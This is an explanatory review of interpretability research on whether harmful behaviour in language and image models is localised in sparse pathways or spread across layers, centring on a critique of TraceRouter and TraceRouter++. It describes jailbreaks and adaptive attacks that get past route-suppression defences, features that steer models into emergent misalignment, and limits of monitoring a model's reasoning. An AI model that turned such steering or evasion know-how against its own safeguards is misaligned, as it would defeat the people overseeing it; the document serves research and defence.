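# Whether harmful behaviours in neural networks are localised in sparse, hierarchical pathways or spread diffusely across layers

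## What it means for a behaviour to be localised or diffuse in a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and training sometimes gives them behaviours their makers did not want. For example, a model may give instructions for hurting someone, or produce hostile responses after further training on a small set of bad examples. Such a behaviour is localised if a small, identifiable part of the network produces it, and diffuse if it arises from many parts that each contribute a little. Researchers disagree about which description fits, partly because the evidence conflicts and partly because they define the terms differently.

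### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights that is used in many of the experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block, a group of parallel attention heads, carries information from one token to another, which is how a verb late in a sentence can agree with a subject near the start. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) processes each token separately. It expands the token's list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to the entries, and compresses the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is usually called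 a neuron.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as an addition:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for the lists after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) for the lists after that layer's attention block has added its output. This running sum is called the residual stream. It matters for the question of location because layer 30 can directly read what layer 3 wrote, unless a layer between them has cancelled it. A signal may pass through any block or bypass it, so a 32-layer model, which has 64 blocks, has 2^64 routes from input to output. A behaviour could in principle use very many of them at once.

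A single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated topics. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents one recognisable thing, such as a language or a sarcastic tone. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis because neurons with mixed meanings can arise even when the model has room for every feature.

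To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity using a few active features from a large dictionary. These features are often much easier to interpret than the neurons. But the same activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives as a reason not to treat any one set of features as the model's real mechanism.

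"Component" is the general word for anything in a network that someone can single out and alter, from one weight up to a whole layer. A circuit is a set of components, together with the influences between them, that accounts for some particular behaviour. The basic tool for finding one is ablation: set a component to zero, or to its average value over some body of text, run the model again and see what changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard tests of a proposed circuit. Let m be a score for the behaviour. Then

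faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(whole model) − m(everything ablated))

If the whole model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 0 and the circuit alone scores 3, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness is the same fraction calculated for the model with the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it suffices for the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because none of the behaviour remains without it.

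Redundancy spoils the simple use of ablation. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, and a search that removes them one at a time will miss both. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which backup attention heads became active after researchers removed the main ones; compensation by whole layers goes by the name of the Hydra effect. (The paper's own view is that some of this apparent repair comes from counterweights that were at work in the intact model all along.)

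### Four questions that share a name

Suppose a study finds that a harmful behaviour depends on 0.0005% of the weights in an eight-billion-weight model, or 40,000 weights. The percentage comes from *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Is the behaviour localised?

A behaviour is sparse if it depends on a small share of a network's components, such as 40,000 weights that make up 0.0005% of the total. Sparsity is separate from concentration in depth, which means that a behaviour occupies a narrow range of consecutive layers. The 40,000 weights could all be in one layer or spread over all 32, at about 1,250 per layer, and the percentage would be the same. The percentage alone is therefore not evidence that the behaviour is confined to a small part of the network.

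Sparsity depends on what one counts. Each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has about 12,000 weights attached to it, so 40,000 weights could make up about three complete neurons, or they could be one weight from each of 40,000 neurons, nearly 9% of the model's total. Arora and colleagues found a similar effect when they studied subject-verb agreement, a harmless grammar task. For the same model and task, circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they counted neurons inside the MLP blocks than when they counted the values those blocks output.

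A behaviour can also be described by how the components behind it are connected. A pathway is a chain of components in successive layers in which each affects the next and the last affects the output. The 40,000 weights might form a single chain, a tree whose branches never rejoin (some researchers claim that harmful content travels this way), or a web whose routes split and merge. The residual stream makes merging easy, since every block adds to the same sum. The weights might also form no real pathway, with each slightly changing the output more or less independently. Knowing where the weights are does not show which of these structures they form. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) used weight-transplant experiments to trace refusal mostly to MLP blocks in the middle of the network. It reports that this work located where the information is stored but has not yet established how the model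 computes with it.

Specificity is the extent to which the components behind a harmful behaviour are uninvolved in harmless tasks. Components can also be sparse without being specific. Yu and colleagues, cited by Orgad and colleagues, found that some models contain individual "super weights" whose removal destroys the model's general abilities. Deleting one would certainly eliminate a harmful behaviour, but it would eliminate the model's useful behaviours too. A claim to have found the components responsible for harm therefore means little without a measurement of how removing them affects ordinary tasks.

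Two papers use "locality" in different senses. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as a criterion for a safety region, a set of components that governs safe behaviour. There it means that altering the region should leave other abilities intact, which is specificity. *TraceRouter* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues against a "locality hypothesis", the assumption that harmful content resides in isolated neurons or features. One could accept locality in the first sense and reject it in the second without contradiction.

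The answers also don't necessarily carry over from one model to the next. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) measured how many attention heads must be removed to destroy 80% of a model's accuracy at recalling simple facts, such as the names of capital cities. On facts that every model in a family knew, this took 50 to 135 heads in the Pythia models but only one in the larger Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, a design in which heads share some of their parameters. However, the two families also had different training data, so the cause is uncertain, and none of the tasks concerned safety. Still, if simple factual recall can depend on one head in some models and dozens in others, the degree to which harmful behaviour is localised may also vary between models.

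### Which behaviour?

"Harmful behaviour" covers several different things that a model can do or fail to do: recognise that a request is harmful, refuse it, produce the harmful content, or show emergent misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, define emergent misalignment as harmful behaviour in unrelated domains after fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow task.

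Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its refusal, which researchers had often treated as one thing. They examined the model's internal activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. At the earlier token, harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to accept them. At the later token, requests clustered by whether the model would accept or refuse them, so harmful requests it would accept lay among the harmless ones. To test for cause, they took harmless requests, added a question about whether the request could do harm, and pushed the internal activity along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the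 model's answer from no to yes. Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same push makes a model refuse, so a model can refuse a request that it represents internally as harmless.

How refusal depends on recognition also seems to vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal tracked harm in two of four models, broader moral content in another, and something in between in the fourth.

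Producing harmful content is distinct from both recognising and refusing harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues found that an intervention which largely removed models' ability to write harmful answers left them able to recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The same intervention only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, which suggests that a misaligned model is doing something other than complying with bad requests. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) points to MLP blocks in late layers as the source of harmful content, while *Localizing Safety Alignment* points to the middle of the network as the source of refusal. These findings do not conflict, because they concern different behaviours.

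Common measures blur these distinctions. Shi and colleagues, for instance, score their method by defence success rate, the percentage of harmful or adversarial prompts that produce no harmful output. A model can score highly by refusing, by misunderstanding the request, or by being too damaged to write a usable answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that among 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models, only 40% were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were unusable or complained about the language. In larger models, refusals made up 70% to 91% of non-harmful answers, so the problem is worst in the small models that interpretability researchers study most often.

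### Three positions

Some researchers hold that single components control the behaviour, and their best evidence comes from emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes one SAE feature that, when amplified, steered a model towards misalignment more than any other. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" because the pretraining text that activated it most strongly consisted of quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter and colleagues studied such features in four open models. Steering one feature made an ordinary model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering such features in a misaligned model brought it back nearly to normal. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, reports single neurons that switch a model's output language or its refusals, though only within a certain range of intervention strength.

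These experiments show that intervening on a component can change a behaviour, but not whether the model ordinarily uses that component to produce it. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction of activity that steers refusal may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

Shi and colleagues propose a "path-level representation hypothesis", in which sensitive content travels along specific routes through successive layers, so they think it is a mistake to focus on single components. They compare suppressing isolated neurons to putting a roadblock at one intersection, which leaves the rest of the road network open. Later in the year, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) restated the hypothesis in *TraceRouter++* as a claim about "distributed causal routing circuits rather than localized units". "Distributed" can mislead here, because the routes cross many layers but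 the method picks out a limited number of components in each. In their view, then, harmful behaviour is sparse but extends through many layers. Much of the support comes from the performance of defences that follow the traced routes, which is somewhat indirect evidence about how the unmodified model works.

The remaining position is that the behaviour is diffuse, or so redundant that no single set of components accounts for it. Li and colleagues took four published methods for finding safety regions and tried to run each on up to ten sets of harmful prompts. They could not reproduce one method. With the other three, the regions found in a given model had only low or moderate overlap. They leave open two explanations, that no well-defined region exists or that current methods cannot find it, and it is hard to see how overlap figures alone could decide between them.

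A behaviour may be partly localised and partly diffuse. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 50 neurons disrupted a "refusal template", meaning fragile trained phrasing, while more robust safety behaviour survived. The paper attributes the surviving behaviour to attention and skip connections (the residual routes around blocks), which an analysis of neurons would miss. If that is right, a few neurons control one part of refusal, while another part is spread out in the same model.

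### What depends on the answer

If a few specific components carry a harmful behaviour, engineers could repair the model by removing them, and if a few carry its safe behaviour, they could freeze those while a customer fine-tunes the rest. Li and colleagues give this kind of protection as a central motive for the search, but it fails if the region to be frozen changes with the prompts used to find it. Redundancy would defeat removal, since other components may take over the behaviour, and low specificity would mean that removal also disrupts other behaviours. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify and causally confirm a mechanism and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

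Monitoring a behaviour requires a readable signal at one point in the model, but not knowledge of what produces that signal or acts on it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the model's internal harmfulness signal. On prompts that use persuasion to get round a model's training, it classified 75% correctly in the model Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect harmful content. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning worked for detecting when an appeal to authority had swayed its answer, but seven attempts to find a place inside the model where an intervention would reliably and selectively change that influence failed. The paper describes the behaviour as "monitorable but not compactly localized under the tested methods" and warns against taking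 the monitor's success as evidence that the mechanism is understood.

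## The claim that harmful content travels along a tree of neurons

Shi and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to show that a harmful behaviour follows a pathway. Their TraceRouter is a procedure for finding and suppressing the neurons that carry harmful meaning from layer to layer. They released it in January 2026 and later presented it at the ICML conference. TraceRouter++, a follow-up by most of the same team, uses the same search with a gentler intervention.

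The experiments cover three kinds of model. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct are language models. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 are multimodal models, which accept both text and images and answer in text. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1 Dev are diffusion models, which generate a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and gradually removing it.

### How the procedure finds a path

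The search begins by choosing a starting layer, which Shi and colleagues call the sensitive onset layer. For each layer l, they measure how much attention passes from the harmful modifiers in a prompt to the noun they describe. In "a man covered in blood", this would be the attention from "blood" to "man". They call the result SA(l). Attention patterns also shift whenever the wording changes, so they compare the prompt with a harmless version of it and measure how much the attention of unrelated words differs, which gives CD(l). The sensitivity score is the average gap between the two over N pairs of prompts:

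SS(l) = (1/N) × Σ [SA(l) − CD(l)]

The onset layer is the first layer where this score is higher than in both neighbouring layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it is layer 3 of 12. Its score was also the most stable when Shi and colleagues repeated the measurement with five sets of harmful contexts.

They then train a sparse autoencoder on the onset layer and look for features that respond to harmful prompts. A feature's score is how often it is active multiplied by its average strength. They calculate this score on harmful prompts, subtract the score on harmless ones, and rank the features by the difference. They set the cut-off where the ranked scores drop sharply, because a few features usually score far higher than the rest.

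The autoencoder's decoder turns these features back into neuron activity:

Z = W_dec × m_sens

Here m_sens stands for the selected features and W_dec for the decoder's weights. The neurons with the largest absolute values in Z become the source neurons, which form the root of the tree.

To trace the sources' influence, Shi and colleagues run each prompt twice, once normally and once with the source neurons set to zero, and record the activity of every neuron in the later layers both times. If a(m) is the normal activity of neuron m and â(m) its activity after the zeroing, the feature influence score (FIS) is

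Δ(m) = average of |a(m) − â(m)|

FIS(m) = f(m) × μ(m) × Δ(m)

where f(m) is how often the neuron's activity is positive and μ(m) is its average value when positive. The top-scoring neurons in each later layer make up the path. A single zeroing therefore serves for the whole network, whereas Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, alter the messages passed along one path at a time.

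Only one of the three factors in the FIS, the shift Δ(m), measures a causal effect. The other two favour neurons that are highly active regardless of the sources. Suppose neuron A is positive 90% of the time and otherwise zero, with an average value of 2 when positive. Zeroing the sources reduces its average activity by 0.1, or about 6%, so it scores 0.9 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Neuron B is positive 20% of the time and otherwise zero, with an average value of 1 when positive. Zeroing the sources silences it completely, a shift of 0.2, so it scores 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.04. The procedure would rank A well above B, although B depends far more on the sources.

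The formula also has no term for the model's output. A theoretical appendix to the first paper treats the FIS as proportional to a neuron's effect on the output, but the FIS measures the sources' effect on the neuron. A neuron could shift a great deal without influencing whether the answer is harmful. The search compares harmful with harmless prompts when it picks features at the onset layer, but the published algorithm does not compare them when it scores the later neurons. Testing whether the path carries harm therefore requires intervening on it.

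### The tree in the figures

Shi and colleagues see a tree when they draw the selected neurons. One feature at the onset layer connects to a handful of neurons in the next layer, which branch to more neurons in the layer after that. They conclude that harmful behaviours come from a "sparse, hierarchical structure of 'critical routing paths', rather than diffuse, layer-wide activations". In the second paper, they draw similar trees for LLaMA3, LLaVA and Stable Diffusion, and take the resemblance as evidence that the structure is universal.

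The drawings show only the top few neurons that the procedure selects in each layer, so they would look sparse even if the zeroing had disturbed a whole layer.

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the tree covers only part of the model. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and a separate network uses them to draw the image. The second paper specifies that the layers in the search are the 12 transformer blocks of the text encoder. The tree therefore shows how the text encoder processes a request for nudity, but not how the other network draws the image. Suppressing the tree presumably removes or alters the sexual content in the description that the image network receives. This is a good way to prevent a harmful image, but it does not identify the circuit that produces one.

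### Suppressing the path in an image generator

The main test uses the nudity prompts from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images. Unmodified, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a defence success rate (DSR) of 82.2% on them, so 17.8% of the prompts produce nudity. Suppressing the path raised the DSR to 99.2%, and amplifying it lowered the DSR to 72.2%. Two other image models showed the same pattern. FLUX.1 Dev's unmodified DSR of 75.6% rose to 92.7% under suppression and fell to 66.6% under amplification. Show-o2's unmodified DSR of 85.6% rose to 93.6% under suppression and fell to 79.4% under amplification.

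This is reasonably good evidence that the selected neurons have something to do with nudity. Damage to the model might explain why one intervention raised the DSR, but it would then be surprising for the opposite intervention to lower it in three models.

Shi and colleagues describe the suppression as physically severing the flow of harmful information. Their formula describes something else. They split a layer's activity Z into the part on the path, Z_P, and the rest, Z_rest, and then calculate

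new Z = (1 − λ) × Z_P + Z_rest

With λ = 0 the model is unchanged. With λ = 1 the first term is zero, which removes the path, and the DSR is 92.8%. The 99.2% comes from λ = 2, where the factor is −1, so each neuron on the path keeps its usual strength but has the opposite sign.

The difference is easier to see in terms of failures. Removing the path cut the share of prompts that produced nudity from 17.8% to 7.2%, and reversing the path cut it to 0.8%. About 40% of the original failures therefore survived removal. If the nudity in those images had been travelling along the path, it would have had nowhere to go, so at least some of it must have reached the image network by another route. Reversing the sign can deal with this because it adds an opposing signal, which may cancel content that arrives from elsewhere. (Each altered layer feeds the next, so the net effect at λ = 2 is hard to work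 out exactly.)

The theoretical appendix fits this interpretation better than the talk of severing does. It approximates the effect of the intervention on L, a measure of harmful output, as

L(new Z) ≈ L(Z) − λ × (∇L · Z_P)

where ∇L is the direction in which the activity would have to change for harmful output to increase fastest. On this approximation, increasing λ pushes the model steadily away from harm, and nothing special happens at λ = 1. The push also has a limit. At λ = 3 the DSR was only slightly higher, at 99.7%, but the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 31.27 to 29.32. At λ = 2 it had fallen by just 0.07 from the original.

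Shi and colleagues also suppressed randomly chosen paths that were as active as the identified ones. The DSR dropped to 68.7%, which rules out the idea that suppressing any highly active neurons would make the model safer. Amplifying the identified path lowered the DSR less, to 72.2%, so suppressing random paths produced more nudity than strengthening the path that supposedly carries it. The drop under amplification is therefore weak evidence by itself. The rise in DSR when the identified path was suppressed is more informative, because suppressing random paths did not produce one.

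The choice of starting layer also gives an odd result. When Shi and colleagues started from the highest peak of the sensitivity score instead of the first, the DSR was 63.7%, and a fixed threshold gave 63.6%. Both are far below the unmodified model's 82.2% and about as bad as suppressing random paths. They conclude that the first peak marks a "causal bottleneck", after which harmful content spreads out and becomes harder to suppress. That could explain why starting later achieves little, but not why it lowers the DSR below that of the unmodified model. In the second paper, which uses the new intervention, the choice hardly matters for Stable Diffusion. The DSR is 99.3% for the first peak, 98.3% for the highest peak and 96.5% for the threshold. The choice matters more for LLaMA3, where the alternatives give 84.8% and 80.8%, compared with 99.5% for the first peak. The bottleneck in Stable Diffusion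 may therefore have been due as much to the first intervention as to the model.

### Whether removing the root is enough

Shi and colleagues argue against localised interventions mainly by comparing the effect of suppressing only the source neurons with that of suppressing the whole path. In their bar chart, suppressing the whole path works better in diffusion, language and multimodal models. In the second paper, suppressing isolated neurons works fairly well on standard benchmarks but much worse against some adversarial prompts. Shi and colleagues infer that harmful content bypasses the suppressed neurons and reaches the output through other routes.

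That inference is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a tree structure. In a tree, every branch gets its signal from the root, so silencing the root should silence the branches, and suppressing the branches as well should add nothing. If it adds a lot, the later neurons must be getting harmful content from somewhere other than the source neurons. The comparison supports the claim that harmful content is spread over several components, but is evidence against the claim that it fans out from one starting point.

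Another possible explanation is that suppressing the whole path has a larger effect simply because it changes more neurons, in more layers, than suppressing only the sources. A fairer comparison would suppress the sources along with enough equally active neurons from outside the path to match the number suppressed in the whole-path condition, and test whether the gap remained.

The first paper compares TraceRouter with SNCE, a method that edits a single neuron, and the results suggest that how localised harmful behaviour appears depends on how difficult the test prompts are. On ordinary nudity prompts, SNCE scored 98.5% and TraceRouter 99.2%. The gap was wider on P4D, a set of prompts optimised to get past safety measures (57.4% against 74.8%), and on violence prompts (82.3% against 93.6%). Editing one neuron can therefore be enough to control the model's response to straightforward requests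 for nudity. Indirect requests seem to affect the image through components that the single-neuron edit misses. TraceRouter blocks more of these requests, but about a quarter of the P4D prompts still succeed.

### Harm or refusal in language models

An image generator like Stable Diffusion has no refusal to speak of; it just draws something. In a language model, a high DSR may reflect either less harmful content or more refusal. The second paper contains an experiment that bears on which it is. Shi and colleagues amplified and suppressed the identified routes in three models and obtained the following DSRs:

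| Model | Unmodified | Routes amplified | Routes suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 63.2% | 75.8% | 61.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.0% | 78.6% | 18.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 82.2% | 73.5% | 98.8% |

In Stable Diffusion, the routes behave as though they carry harmful content. In LLaMA3 and LLaVA, the effects are reversed. Amplifying the routes makes the model safer and suppressing them makes it less safe, so whatever they carry in these two models helps the model avoid harmful answers.

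In the caption to these results, Shi and colleagues attribute the safety gains to "refusal amplification". In an appendix they say, more cautiously, that the routes help process harmfulness and contribute to refusal further on, without encoding refusal directly. They base this on the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The appendix's account seems more plausible, because the search selects features that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, as a feature that registers harm would. But the experiment cannot show which account is right, since the DSR would rise whether the routes carried recognition of harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues' test might show this. If amplifying the routes made the model start answering yes when asked whether a harmless request could do harm, the routes would be carrying recognition.

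The two language-based models also differ from each other. In LLaVA, suppression lowered the score by 30.8 points, so the model seems to depend heavily on these routes. In LLaMA3, it lowered the score by 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4 over five runs, which is close to no effect. The unmodified LLaMA3 did have safety to lose. Its 63.2% is an average over five kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training), and it scored between 87% and 98% on three of them. LLaMA3 apparently avoids harmful answers mostly by some other means, even though strengthening these routes can make it avoid more of them.

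All of this is hard to reconcile with the first paper, in which Shi and colleagues report that suppressing the path in LLaMA3 raised the DSR from 63.2% to 99.6%, a rise they attribute to blocking harmful content. When they reran the original TraceRouter for the second paper, it scored 99.2%. In that same paper, however, suppressing the routes in the same model scored only 61.4%, and a "hard intervention" on the routes scored 74.2%.

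Shi and colleagues do not reconcile these figures. Reversing the sign of the factor λ would not obviously explain the difference. They do not give λ's value for language models in the first paper and say only that they tuned it to balance safety and usefulness. But if removing the routes makes LLaMA3 slightly less safe, then by the linear approximation in that paper's appendix, reversing them should make it less safe still. The two versions may instead pick out different neurons, since Shi and colleagues retuned the autoencoder in between. In that case "the route" in LLaMA3 would depend on the settings of the search.

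The first paper's explanation has another problem. In its examples, the treated language models refuse harmful requests clearly and politely, and a model normally has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it. If the intervention had removed the harmful meaning, the model would probably have misunderstood the request and answered an innocent version of it, much as Stable Diffusion draws a clothed figure. The refusals suggest that the harmful meaning got through and that the intervention changed how the model responded to it.

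TraceRouter++ has the same problem in a different form. Instead of multiplying the activity of the selected neurons, it moves each one towards the values it takes on safe prompts. If v is the neuron's current value, the new value is

T(v) = F_safe⁻¹(F_unsafe(v))

where F_unsafe(v) is the share of unsafe-prompt values that lie at or below v, and F_safe⁻¹ finds the value with the same rank among the safe ones. A neuron at its 90th percentile for harmful prompts moves to its 90th percentile for safe prompts. The technique comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. The safe prompts come from a pool of benign requests, so the intervention makes a harmful prompt look more like a benign one, neuron by neuron. If the routes registered harm and passed it on to refusal, this should make the model more willing to help. It had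 the opposite effect, raising LLaMA3's DSR to 99.5%.

Part of the explanation may be that the intervention matches safe activity only neuron by neuron. Afterwards, 0.1% of the discrepancy remained in the individual neurons' distributions, but 33% remained in the joint distribution, which includes how the neurons vary together. The treated activity is therefore unlike what the model would produce on benign prompts, and how the model processes it is unknown.

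Other work supports the idea that language models have a route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. *How Alignment Routes* describes a circuit in which one attention head, the gate, triggers another, the amplifier, and reports the same arrangement in twelve models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In the larger models, bands of heads in neighbouring layers replace the single heads. Varying the detection signal that feeds the circuit moved the models continuously between refusing, evading and answering. On safety prompts, the same intervention turned refusals into harmful guidance, so the models could still produce it. This circuit controls whether harmful content appears, which is different from carrying the content.

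*How Alignment Routes* also gives a reason to be careful with zeroing as a test. In the 72-billion-parameter model, zeroing heads one at a time gave effects up to 58 times weaker and missed gates found by interchange testing, which replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. TraceRouter's only causal step also relies on zeroing, but it zeroes a group of neurons together, so it should be less likely to miss such components.

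### How much the tracing contributes

Since the FIS multiplies three quantities, it is natural to ask which of them matter. Shi and colleagues selected neurons using every combination of the three and measured the DSR each time:

| Score used to select neurons | LLaMA3 | LLaVA | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency × magnitude × shift | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Frequency × magnitude | 98.4% | 87.0% | 97.6% |
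| Frequency × shift | 95.6% | 86.8% | 98.3% |
| Magnitude × shift | 93.2% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Frequency only | 98.6% | 63.4% | 97.7% |
| Magnitude only | 98.4% | 86.2% | 97.5% |
| Shift only | 97.2% | 66.8% | 97.6% |
| Unmodified model | 63.2% | 49.0% | 82.2% |

Frequency is the share of the time that a neuron is positive when the model runs normally. It can be measured without zeroing any neurons, and it doesn't show what a neuron causes. When the later neurons were chosen by frequency alone, the defence scored 98.6% in LLaMA3, within a point of the full method, and 97.7% in Stable Diffusion, against 99.3% for the full method. Tracing influence from the source neurons therefore adds very little to the defence in these two models, so the defence's success is weak evidence that the traced path is real.

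In LLaVA, by contrast, frequency alone gave a DSR of 63.4%, and the full score gave 99.4%. Adding the causal shift to frequency and magnitude raised the DSR by 12.4 points, so in this model zeroing neurons seems to find some that the simpler measures miss. But the shift alone reached only 66.8%, less than magnitude alone. If the shift identified the path that carries the behaviour, one would expect it to do better on its own.

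Some of the results look erratic. In LLaMA3, magnitude alone gave 98.4% and shift alone 97.2%, but their product gave 93.2%. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, since the standard deviations are all below one point. Many different sets of neurons evidently work about equally well in LLaMA3, and small differences in how they are ranked raise or lower the result by a few points.

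The second paper's random controls are the best evidence on the other side. Applying the new intervention at the same strength to random paths gave 62.8% in LLaMA3, 51.0% in LLaVA and 84.7% in Stable Diffusion, all within three points of the unmodified models. It clearly matters which neurons one changes. These controls are also easier to interpret than the first paper's, where random suppression did real damage. But a random neuron is probably less active than a selected one, and the table shows that selecting by activity alone finds effective neurons in two of the three models. To show that the tracing matters, the control should use neurons that are as active as the selected ones but not influenced by the sources.

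Halving the number of selected features reduced the DSR to 88.6% in LLaMA3, 81.6% in LLaVA and 96.3% in Stable Diffusion. Doubling it gave no further improvement. The effect therefore grows with the number of selected features and then levels off, which is compatible with a limited set of important neurons but does not look like a chain that breaks when one link is missing.

The size of the autoencoder also mattered. In the first paper, Shi and colleagues varied the number of features between 16 and 128 times the number of input dimensions. The DSR on the nudity prompts stayed between 98.8% and 99.2%, and they concluded that the method is insensitive to this choice. In the second paper they tried smaller dictionaries and found a narrow optimum at four times the number of input dimensions. Doubling the dictionary to eight times lowered the DSR from 99.3% to 88.1% in Stable Diffusion and from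 99.4% to 76.4% in LLaVA. The two papers use different interventions, so these results do not directly contradict each other. But a dictionary twice as large should be able to represent the same harmful concept, and a path that exists in the model should not become so much harder to find.

### The case from performance

The practical results are the best argument for the pathway view. In the first paper's tests on five kinds of jailbreak, TraceRouter raised Mistral's average DSR from 6.6% to 98.8%. The next best method, HumorReject, reached 96.6%, and circuit breakers, a well-known defence that retrains the model's internal activity, reached 90.6%. On LLaMA3, the three methods reached 99.6%, 98.8% and 97.4%. On harmful instructions hidden in images, TraceRouter raised LLaVA's DSR from 49.0% to 99.6%.

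The method reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.8 points in LLaMA3 and 0.5 in Mistral, and accuracy on a test of image understanding fell by 0.3 in LLaVA. In FLUX.1 Dev, a much newer image generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector found 68 exposed body parts, down from 275, though the images matched their prompts somewhat less well. The method's success on such different architectures is fair evidence that it detects something real about how they process harmful prompts.

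TraceRouter++ also causes few extra refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which many defences handle badly. When Shi and colleagues tested the models on such requests, the refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 3.5% in LLaMA3 and from 1.2% to 2.3% in Mistral. Two competing methods raised LLaMA3's rate to 27.6% and 39.6%. So the high DSRs do not come from refusing requests indiscriminately, and the small losses in accuracy make it unlikely that they come from a broken model. Two other language models labelled each answer independently, and three human annotators, who did not know which defence had been used, judged the disputed or ambiguous cases.

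These results show that the interventions are selective. They are weaker evidence that a pathway explains the selectivity, because competing defences score within a few points without tracing any path. HumorReject reaches 98.8% on LLaMA3, compared with TraceRouter's 99.6%, and neither score is strong evidence of how harmful behaviour is organised.

No independent group appears to have replicated either paper or published a detailed critique. Shi and colleagues note in the summary for general readers that accompanies the conference version that the results "need broader replication". The closest to a replication so far is their own rerun of TraceRouter in the second paper, with five random seeds. The safety results were similar, at 98.8% on the nudity prompts compared with 99.2% originally. The loss in CLIP score was larger, at 0.59 instead of 0.07.

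The second paper also tests attackers who know about the defence. In the standard tests, automated attacks search for text that gets past the original model, and the researchers then try that text on the defended one. When Shi and colleagues let an attack search against the defended model directly, the DSR of TraceRouter++ fell to 73.4% in LLaMA3 and 52.4% in Mistral. These scores are still better than those of the undefended models, which were 58.4% and 4.8%. But nearly half of the attacks on Mistral succeeded, so suppressing routes is open to the same objection as suppressing single neurons, that adversarial prompts can get round it.

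## Tracing connections one at a time: feature circuits and attribution graphs

TraceRouter's feature influence score includes every later change, so it cannot show whether the sources affect a neuron directly or through something in between. Other methods measure each connection separately, and researchers have used them to map refusals, a jailbreak and a hidden goal.

### Measuring a single connection

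Path patching starts with two prompts that differ in one relevant way, such as a harmful request and a harmless version of it. The researcher records a source component's activity on both, then runs the model on the harmful prompt while giving one target component the source's value from the harmless prompt. Every other component still receives the source's original value, so any change in the target is due to that one connection.

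Suppose the source's activity is 2 on the harmful prompt and 0 on the harmless one. It feeds the target directly with a weight of 0.3. It also feeds an intermediate neuron with a weight of 0.5, and that neuron feeds the target with a weight of 0.8. Patching only the direct connection lowers the target by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the path-specific effect. Replacing the source's value everywhere lowers it by 0.6 + (2 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.4, which is the total effect.

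Path patching needs a separate run for each connection, and a thousand neurons can form about 500,000 pairs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect of v ≈ (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

Here v(x) and v(x′) are the component's activity on the two prompts, and ∂m/∂v is the gradient, the rate at which the score m changes as v changes. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. To estimate a connection, the researcher uses the target's activity in place of m.

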